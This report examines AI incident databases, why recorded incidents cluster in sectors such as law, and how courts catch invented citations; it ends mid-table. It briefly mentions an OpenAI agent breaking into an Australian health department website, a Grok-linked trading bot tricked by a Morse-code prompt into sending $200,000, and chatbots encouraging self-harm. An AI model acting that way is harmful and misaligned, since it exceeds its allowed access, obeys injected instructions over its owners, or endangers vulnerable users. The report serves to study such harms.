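# Why AI incidents cluster in some sectors, and what that means for where to test AI first

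## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot made up, and a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice to phone her mother and ask for money. Researchers and international bodies collect incidents in public databases, mostly from news stories. Policymakers, companies and insurers use these databases to learn where AI goes wrong.

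Recorded AI incidents cluster in some sectors. Court filings with invented citations appear month after month, while AI failures on factory floors hardly appear. AI may do more damage in law than in manufacturing, but a sector can also accumulate entries because it uses a lot of AI, because of the kind of task AI performs there, or because courts, regulators and reporters watch it closely. Anyone deciding where to test AI systems before release has to tell these explanations apart, because testing is most useful where AI does the most harm, which may not be where the most incidents are recorded.

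Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 on what counts as an incident. For their own purposes, they counted both events that caused harm and near misses. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes both. Its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. They include the word "alleged" because they do not judge whether each claim is true. To decide whether AI played a part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

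Under the test for near harm, an event counts if a bank employee stops a customer who is about to send money to a voice-cloning fraudster. It usually does not count if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The count can therefore include accidents avoided in a sector that relies on alert staff but leave out those avoided in a sector with good automatic stops.

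The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

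An AI system usually has a provider, which develops or supplies it, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. When a hospital buys software to read scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### How the databases are built

The AIID began as a spreadsheet, and people still do most of the work. Contributors submit sources, chiefly news articles, which are known as "reports". Editors decide which event each report documents, and their account of that event is an "incident". Ten articles, a lawsuit and a regulator's letter about one crash make a single incident with twelve reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the database when it held just over 750 incidents, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses it when it held 962. The database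 had passed 6,173 reports by May 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026), and its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

The amount of harm varies from one incident to another. Among the summer's additions listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one entry covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat platform Discord reportedly banned by mistake. In each of two other entries, scammers sent a Florida household AI-generated pictures of its missing dog.

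The AI Incident Database also credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The next named contributor has 93. Atherton's choice of reading therefore affects which incidents the database includes. In the summer of 2026, for example, Atherton worked backwards through local news from Kosovo, and at least fifteen of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern that small country. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

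The OECD's monitor, AIM, is automated. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. AIM takes the events related to AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model filters out those that look unrelated to harm or danger, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label most of its articles received. Another model uses three of the articles to write the summary and assign details such as the country and harm type. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and a model checks whether any of them should be grouped with it.

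This last step matters because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of a single accident usually lasts longer than that. Newspapers may report a patient's injury in March, the family's lawsuit in June and the settlement a year later. Unless the similarity check connects these reports, AIM will hold three entries. One AIM entry, dated 10 November 2026, concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department's website. The break-in happened in June, and the November news was the government's plan for an AI regulator. If the June coverage also has an entry, AIM counts the breach twice.

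AIM held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from the roughly 17,991 the OECD showed in late September. AIM's total is more than eleven times the AIID's highest incident number, but the two totals measure different things. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the databases earlier in the year, when hazards made up 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 entries, so over a third described no actual harm. The OECD describes AIM as a monitor of "media discourse", and its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data to track how coverage shifts between themes.

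A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, is broader. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its curators work by hand. An old description of the repository, preserved in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives its size as more than 1,000 entries.

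*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a small catalogue that documents such choices, shows how much depends on them. It covers failures of AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. A search of 17 kinds of source found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Of the remaining 487 records, 285 came from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks and failures in actual use, and 179 of those involved real harm. The share of harmful events in the whole catalogue, 38%, therefore mostly reflects how many records came from each of these two groups.

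### Exposure, harm rate and recording probability

None of these collections is a random sample, and none shows how often people used AI without trouble. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes at least three quantities. Exposure is the number of occasions on which an AI system could cause a given harm, such as filings drafted, scans read or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harm, once it has happened, ends up in a given public record. Multiplied together, they give the count:

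**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Take two imaginary sectors over one year.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (AI decisions) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 100 |
| Recording probability | 20% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 2 |

There are 100 harms in each sector, but A has ten times as many records as B. Each AI decision in B is also ten times as likely to hurt someone as one in A. A regulator who sent testers to the sector with the most records would therefore send them to A, which has the safer system.

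The equation holds by definition, provided each recorded harm makes one record. The count will be higher than the product if there are duplicates, and lower if entries combine several harms, as the one for Discord's bans does. The equation is useful for checking inferences, because a difference in counts implies a difference in danger only if exposure and recording probability are known or can reasonably be treated as equal. Atherton and McGregor give researchers much the same advice about their own database, and add that a sector without records may still have incidents.

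### Six filters between a harm and a record

Recording probability is the hardest of the three to estimate, partly because it is a product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters, all of which a harm must pass to appear in a database.

Someone must first notice the harm. A car crash is obvious, but an applicant whom a credit model scores slightly too low receives a refusal that looks like any other. Slow, subtle and widely spread harms tend to go unnoticed. Someone must then recognise that AI was involved. The FBI's complaint centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and only about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. The share that involved AI is probably higher, since victims have little way of knowing whether a fraudster used it to make a video or write a message.

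For a harm to be counted, a record of it must also survive. An employee who fixes a bad output without noting it leaves no record, and institutions that keep poor files lose even serious cases. The record must then reach someone willing to report it. Companies have reasons to keep failures private, and victims often stay silent too. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

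The database may miss even a published report. English-language stories about famous companies are the most likely to be included, and the Kosovo entries exist only because an editor went looking for them. Finally, the event has to fall within the database's scope. The AIID normally leaves out service outages, statistical disparities that nobody can trace to particular events, and errors that someone catches in a private draft. An invented citation therefore counts as an incident if it reaches a judge, but not if a colleague deletes it before filing.

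Because losses multiply, modest differences at each filter become large ones by the end. If harms in one sector have a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, about 53% of them reach the database. If the chance is 60% in another sector, about 5% do. Two sectors with the same number of harms would then differ about elevenfold in recorded incidents.

Deepfake investment scams show roughly how much harm the count misses. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 matching incidents in the AIID for 2025, while the FBI received 4,400 complaints of AI-related investment fraud. If these victims complained as rarely as those in the older surveys, 4,400 complaints would represent some 92,000 victims. The comparison is good only for orders of magnitude, because one AIID entry can cover many people and not every complaint that mentions AI involves a deepfake. Even so, the estimated number of victims is several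 orders of magnitude larger than the number of AIID incidents.

The harms that get recorded tend to be sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and their victims tend to be vocal and speak English. Mengesha and colleagues add that these harms often come from regulated sectors, where oversight can increase the number of records even while it reduces the number of harms.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

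Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure in a case where the counts had risen steeply. They begin with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Here they considered all conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many a chatbot encouraged either one or failed to discourage it. They compared 2024 with 2025.

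Nobody publishes the number of relevant conversations, so it was estimated from proxies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Weekly US users of all chatbots grew from an estimated 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of traffic to AI platforms and the roughly 18% of its users who live in the US. Applying the 0.15% rate throughout gives an exposure of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

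To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's published tests of how often its models gave undesired answers in such conversations. From these tests they took failure rates of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates month by month gives 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
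| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The entries in AIM rose almost tenfold, while the estimated harm less than doubled and the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. The researchers then removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the 77 entries for 2025, which left three individual cases.

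The estimate depends on some large assumptions. It assumes that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's users and that every chatbot answers like ChatGPT's default model, although OpenAI's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. It does not adjust for age or for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, and most of the widely reported deaths involve teenagers. OpenAI also ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so a 60% failure share probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary ones.

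Another weakness is that dividing harm by exposure only returns the failure share, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by that share. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they put in, and the drop to 0.33 comes from OpenAI's account of its own model updates, weighted by the number of people using chatbots each month. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from one company's tests, and the user estimates don't strengthen that evidence.

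Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", their label for growing exposure with a falling harm rate, 9.8% to "Escalating", where both grow, and 31.6% to "Unclassifiable". The label "Mitigating" is awkward because the total number of harmful responses rose by 1.6 million.

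The method works better with better records. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from around 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles, and the simulation gave "Mitigating" 91%. The researchers declined to answer for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Data breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in the source they used, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. They suspected that the fall had more to do with who contributed data that year than with the attackers.

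Each of these comparisons uses the same source at two points in time. If a database misses 99% of cases in both years, the omission cancels out of the trend. Omissions can distort a comparison between sectors, though, because some sectors' failures are more likely to become public than others'. A court filing is usually public from the day a lawyer submits it, while a factory's maintenance log may never be published. Comparing sectors therefore requires some outside evidence on how each sector's failures become public.

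### Whose sector?

Counting incidents by sector also requires deciding which sector each incident belongs to. Suppose a fraudster uses voice-cloning software to imitate a bank customer's son on the phone and persuades her to transfer $10,000. Classifying the incident by provider puts it in the technology sector, because the provider is the company that made the software. Classifying it by deployer leaves it without a sector, because the AIID counts attackers as deployers and the usual statistics don't assign fraudsters to an industry. The victim is a private individual, but if the bank refunds her, the loss falls on the finance sector, even though the bank may not have used any AI.

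The industry labels in AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, can be loose. In November 2026 it filed a scam in Turkey under "Digital security". Criminals had imitated the writing style of hacked WhatsApp users to ask their contacts for money. The "Financial and insurance services" label was given both to a British fraudster's attempt to move a share price with takeover documents forged by ChatGPT and to a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years. Job cuts at the airline Qantas appeared under "Mobility and autonomous vehicles". None of these cases involved a failure of a bank's or an insurer's own AI system, and the Qantas case did not involve a vehicle.

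The AIID lists developers, deployers and harmed parties separately, so researchers can choose which group to count by. But sector is one of several optional fields, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors fill these in inconsistently.

Sorting incidents by victim shows which groups suffer. For deciding where to test, the deployer's sector is usually more useful, because the deployer can try out the system in its own setting before relying on it. On that basis, the cloned-voice call is not a failure of AI in banking, and no test of the bank's lending or customer-service models would have prevented it. If the bank also used AI to screen transfers for fraud and it missed this one, the bank could have tested that second system.

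## Which sectors have the most recorded incidents?

Among legal services, healthcare, insurance, finance and manufacturing, which sector has the most recorded incidents depends on the source. Healthcare has the most according to the sector labels attached to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Legal services have the most in the database's newest entries and in US federal court opinions. A study of listed companies would put manufacturing first, because two of the companies with the most incidents make cars.

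### Sector labels in the AI Incident Database

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by the sector in which the AI system was used. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* show the results for all labelled incidents and, separately, for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. An incident meets that definition only if someone or something suffered harm that followed directly from an AI system's behaviour.

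| Sector | All labelled incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8 | 4 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 |
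| Manufacturing | 3 | 0 |
| All sectors, including those not shown | 268 | 174 |

Information and communication accounts for almost a third of the labels. Health, professional services, finance and insurance, and manufacturing together have 33, or 12%. With numbers this small, a few more entries could change the order. A stricter definition of harm would also exclude eight health incidents, more than half of that sector's total, because either nobody was harmed or the annotators could not tie the harm to an AI system. Under the same definition, 14 of the 16 law enforcement incidents still count.

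Two of the five sectors also have no category of their own. Insurance is grouped with banking and investment, and legal services with accountancy, engineering and scientific research.

The sector labels cover at most 268 incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in the whole database on 27 July 2026, so about five in six have no sector label. The charts are undated, but the mix of sectors suggests that the labelled incidents are old. Only eight are in the category that includes law, whereas the AIID added 29 entries about faulty legal documents and other formal records in six months of 2026.

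A newer count could come from AIM, which has an industry filter. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, instead groups reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. The filter can return few results. When Mengesha and colleagues used it to look for AI-enabled data breaches at large financial and insurance firms, they found three matches for one period and four for the next, in a sector with 927 confirmed breaches of all kinds.

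### Fraud and deepfakes

Most recent analyses of the AIID sort incidents by kind of harm rather than by sector, and they show a large rise in deliberate misuse. In an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this group, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 61% of 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 as misuse and 27% as unreliable outputs, such as invented facts.

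The pattern continued in 2026. Atherton groups new AIID entries by theme in a quarterly roundup. The table combines the roundups for February to April and May to July, and merges a few of the smaller groups.

| Theme | February–April | May–July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| Political manipulation and misinformation | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records | 10 | 19 | 29 |
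| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Sexual images and sexualised harassment | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Gambling, employment and pricing | 3 | 5 | 8 |
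| Total | 109 | 148 | 257 |

Scams, political manipulation and sexual images make up 113 of the 257 entries, or 44%, and most of them involve synthetic video, pictures or voices. Part of this share again reflects where Atherton looked. Nine of the 22 scams in the February to April batch took place in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several of the nine date from 2024 or earlier.

We can learn little from these entries about how well any sector uses AI. At least twelve entries in the same batch relate to health, but ten of them are scams that sold health products, often with fake endorsements from doctors. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned of videos in which clinicians seemed to recommend weight-loss patches. Atherton describes only two failures of clinical AI in the batch: a sepsis alert that nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient unsuitable fluids, and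 a navigation system that allegedly misguided a surgeon during a sinus operation.

Finance has the same problem. In one of the summer's entries, an Ontario pensioner lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. In another, which does concern a financial tool, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok send them $200,000 in crypto tokens.

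The formal records group is closer to a count for one sector, but it covers more than law. At least 11 of its 29 entries concern court filings or rulings. Others include a South African policy paper with invented references, a KPMG report and a newspaper column. The physical systems group covers robotaxis, delivery robots, humanoid robots, surgical navigation and a naval vessel, but Atherton's descriptions of it mention no factory machinery.

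Many cases of misuse cannot be assigned to a company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM, then removed duplicates and events without harm, which left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 3,828 (43%) involved malicious use, and the records for 1,706 of those listed no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI. So as fraud grows, a count by deployer covers a smaller share of recorded incidents.

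### Federal court opinions

Court opinions give a different picture because they do not depend on press coverage. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched a US government archive for federal opinions with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727, dated from 2006 to April 2026, and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. They developed categories by hand and had GPT-5, a language model, sort most of the remaining 559 into them.

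| Topic | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

The paper also gives legal proceedings a 27% share, which implies 127 opinions. Its other figures are consistent only with 217, so two digits were probably swapped.

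Legal services have far more recorded incidents than the other four sectors, although not all of the 217 court opinions describe a failure. Most concern a party that submitted AI-generated documents, while others only set rules for using AI during a case. In a dispute involving the University of Nebraska Medical Center, for example, the court let the parties use closed legal AI tools but barred them from uploading confidential information to platforms that train on users' data.

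In the other 342 opinions, medical AI and self-driving vehicles each account for less than 5% of the technologies in dispute. In CSET's labels, however, transport ranks third. One reason for the difference is that ordinary injury claims usually go to state courts, which the study does not cover. The search would also miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system".

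Yu and Hutson compared their topics with the types of risk recorded in the AIID in March 2026. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance accounted for about 15% of incidents, but only 4% of court opinions. Disinformation and surveillance accounted for 8.5% of incidents and had no clear counterpart in court. Intellectual property was more common in the opinions than in the AIID, where the closest category held two incidents, or 0.2%.

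Lawsuits probably cluster where the law gives people a usable claim. A novelist whose books a company copied to train a model can sue for copyright infringement. Someone who suspects that a government algorithm discriminates may have to prove that the discrimination was intentional, which is hard when outsiders can't see how the system works. Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court, and a near miss usually gives nobody grounds to sue.

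The comparison is rough because one person matched the two sets of categories. Labels for the same database can also differ. Yu and Hutson counted 193 incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, while MIT's older tracker listed 329 under the same heading.

### Company filings

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do this in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and can be liable for misleading statements. If companies reported AI failures there, the filings would be a first-hand record of incidents in each sector.

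Allmendinger and colleagues tested this on the 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents for which an organisation involved had filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it. They used a language model to sort both the incidents and the AI risks described in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or false information, and then looked for matches between the two.

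In 950 cases, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards and in seven only beforehand. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

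Matching by type of risk is a loose standard, because a general warning about inaccurate AI can match any error. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. But they have become more willing to name types of risk. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the AI system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it. Filings are therefore likely to be least informative about hospitals, banks and factories that buy their AI from suppliers.

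Chincholikar and Chawla used a stricter test and only the AIID. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, linked 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies, and searched each company's filings from the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
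| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents for which the search had found no specific disclosure, and they found none. The incidents that companies did disclose to investors tended to involve large costs or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi unit, Cruise. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

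The two studies share many incidents, so they do not independently confirm each other. Most incidents in both samples also involve technology companies. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched.

No bank is among the ten companies with the most incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample. UnitedHealth, a health insurer that also provides care, has three incidents, one of which concerned a company it had not yet bought. Law firms are absent because most are private partnerships, which do not file with the SEC.

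Sorting incidents by the company's industry would put Tesla's 36 and General Motors' 14 under manufacturing, giving it at least 50, far more than the other four sectors. But 12 of General Motors' incidents came from Cruise, whose cars drove on public roads. If the aim is to learn where AI fails, those 12 belong under transport, because they provide no evidence about robots on an assembly line.

British annual reports contain even fewer incidents. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 reports that 1,362 UK-listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. The model flagged nine passages as descriptions of actual harm. The researchers checked them by hand and kept five, from four reports.

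The same reports discuss possible harm much more often. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports gave a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In finance, 47% of reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 37% in health, but more than half of the finance companies were investment funds rather than operating businesses.

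Reporting rules and company size seem to affect whether companies mention AI risk at least as much as sector does. Among the 100 largest companies on the London exchange, 69% of reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6% on the exchange's junior market, which has lighter governance rules.

Experts also consider finance exposed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 risks from AI. They rated information and national security the most vulnerable, and finance also scored high. These ratings are judgements about what could go wrong, whereas CSET's labels include only seven incidents in finance and insurance. Banks may be good at catching errors before they do harm, or at keeping them private, but we can't tell which from the ratings or the annual reports.

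### The five sectors compared

The columns below use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. The roundup column counts failures of AI used within the sector and excludes scams that only use the sector's name. Its figures are minimums because they include only entries that Atherton's titles or descriptions identify as such failures.

| Sector | AI Incident Database: labelled incidents (meeting CSET's definition) | Atherton: new entries, February–July 2026 | Yu and Hutson: federal opinions | Chincholikar and Chawla: incidents at the ten companies with the most | Jaworski and Sutton: 2025 reports mentioning AI risk |
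|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 8 (4), with other professional services | 11 | 217, not all about failures | None | No figure |
| Healthcare | 15 (7) | 3 | Medical AI in under 5% of the other 342 | 3, at UnitedHealth | 37% |
| Insurance | Included in finance | None identified | No category | The same 3, at UnitedHealth | No separate figure |
| Finance | 7 (4), with insurance | 1, a trading bot | No category | None | 47% |
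| Manufacturing | 3 (0) | None identified | No category | 50, at Tesla and General Motors | No overall figure |

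## Why have courts caught so many AI errors by lawyers?

A lawyer's brief that relies on an invented case goes to an opponent who wants to discredit it and a judge who has to rule on it. Either can look up the case, and if it does not exist, the judge may say so in a public decision. Few other AI errors reach readers with so much reason to check, which helps explain why legal services lead the newest incident counts.

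### From one case to 2,334

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included quotations from them. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named in the fake decisions.

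*Mata* is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database behind most counts of such errors. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database covers cases in which a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on content that generative AI made up. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions that leave the use of AI unconfirmed. The court does not have to punish anyone, so cases that ended in a warning count equally with those that ended in a fine.

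| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Of the 2,184 cases in October, 1,492 came from the United States, where court records are easier to get than in most countries. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases that month, including suspected ones.

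Better searching probably does not explain most of the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from earlier years, as eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) pointed out. It still hadn't by October 2026, when the legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database and counted the US entries that involved a lawyer. Vaquill found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026.

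The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models. But some of the fall may disappear, because decisions take time to reach the database. Robert's figures imply 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

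### How an invented case gets caught

An American case citation works like an address. "995 F.2d 348" refers to page 348 of volume 995 in a series of law reports. A language model that has learned the format can produce a plausible address with no case behind it, or put the wrong name on a real one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at that address, which actually belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

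Models often guess when they lack the right case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from US court opinions and asked them to choose, from a list, what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so the right choice was "none of these". Six inexpensive language models picked one of the wrong answers in 38% to 86% of these passages. More capable models may do better, but many people use cheap ones.

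The lawyer who signs the brief then has to check the citation, because they are responsible for the brief's contents whichever tool produced them. Some lawyers do not check, and others believe the software has done it for them. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes how nonexistent legal authorities got into eight filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI said she thought it checked citations and was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a paid legal database, but neither was true.

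Opposing lawyers read the brief next, because they have to answer it. To argue that a precedent does not apply, they try to find the case and read it. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyers found six fake cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases in later filings, which brought the total to 23.

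Opponents can also gain from reporting a fake, because it damages the other side's credibility and the court may make that side pay for the time spent checking. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case because of the citations.

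If the opponents miss a fake citation, the judge or a law clerk may find it. This happened in a Delaware case that Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covered in November. Courts commonly order the lawyer to explain the citation, then describe the episode in a written decision. Charlotin finds these decisions through tips, targeted searches and software.

An invented case passes almost all of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues identified. An expert with a motive looks for it, the brief stays in the court's files, and the decision that discusses it is usually public. An invented case is also strong evidence that someone used AI, because Liu and colleagues found that such fabrications were rare before language models. Courts can reach that conclusion without knowing which tool was used. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer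 listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Invented references also appear in policy papers and consultants' reports, but there no opposing side looks them up.

### Small firms and people without lawyers

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind 114 US cases in Charlotin's database. They worked for 127 law firms and two government offices. Of these 129 employers, 65 (50%) were solo practices and another 51 (40%) were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

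Most American law firms are small, so these shares need a baseline, which Pfefferkorn does not give. The table shows what the 127 law firms would imply under three assumptions about how many lawyers in private practice work alone or in firms of up to 25.

| Assumed share of lawyers in small firms | Small firms' share of incidents, divided by their share of lawyers | Incidents per lawyer, compared with larger firms |
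|---|---|---|
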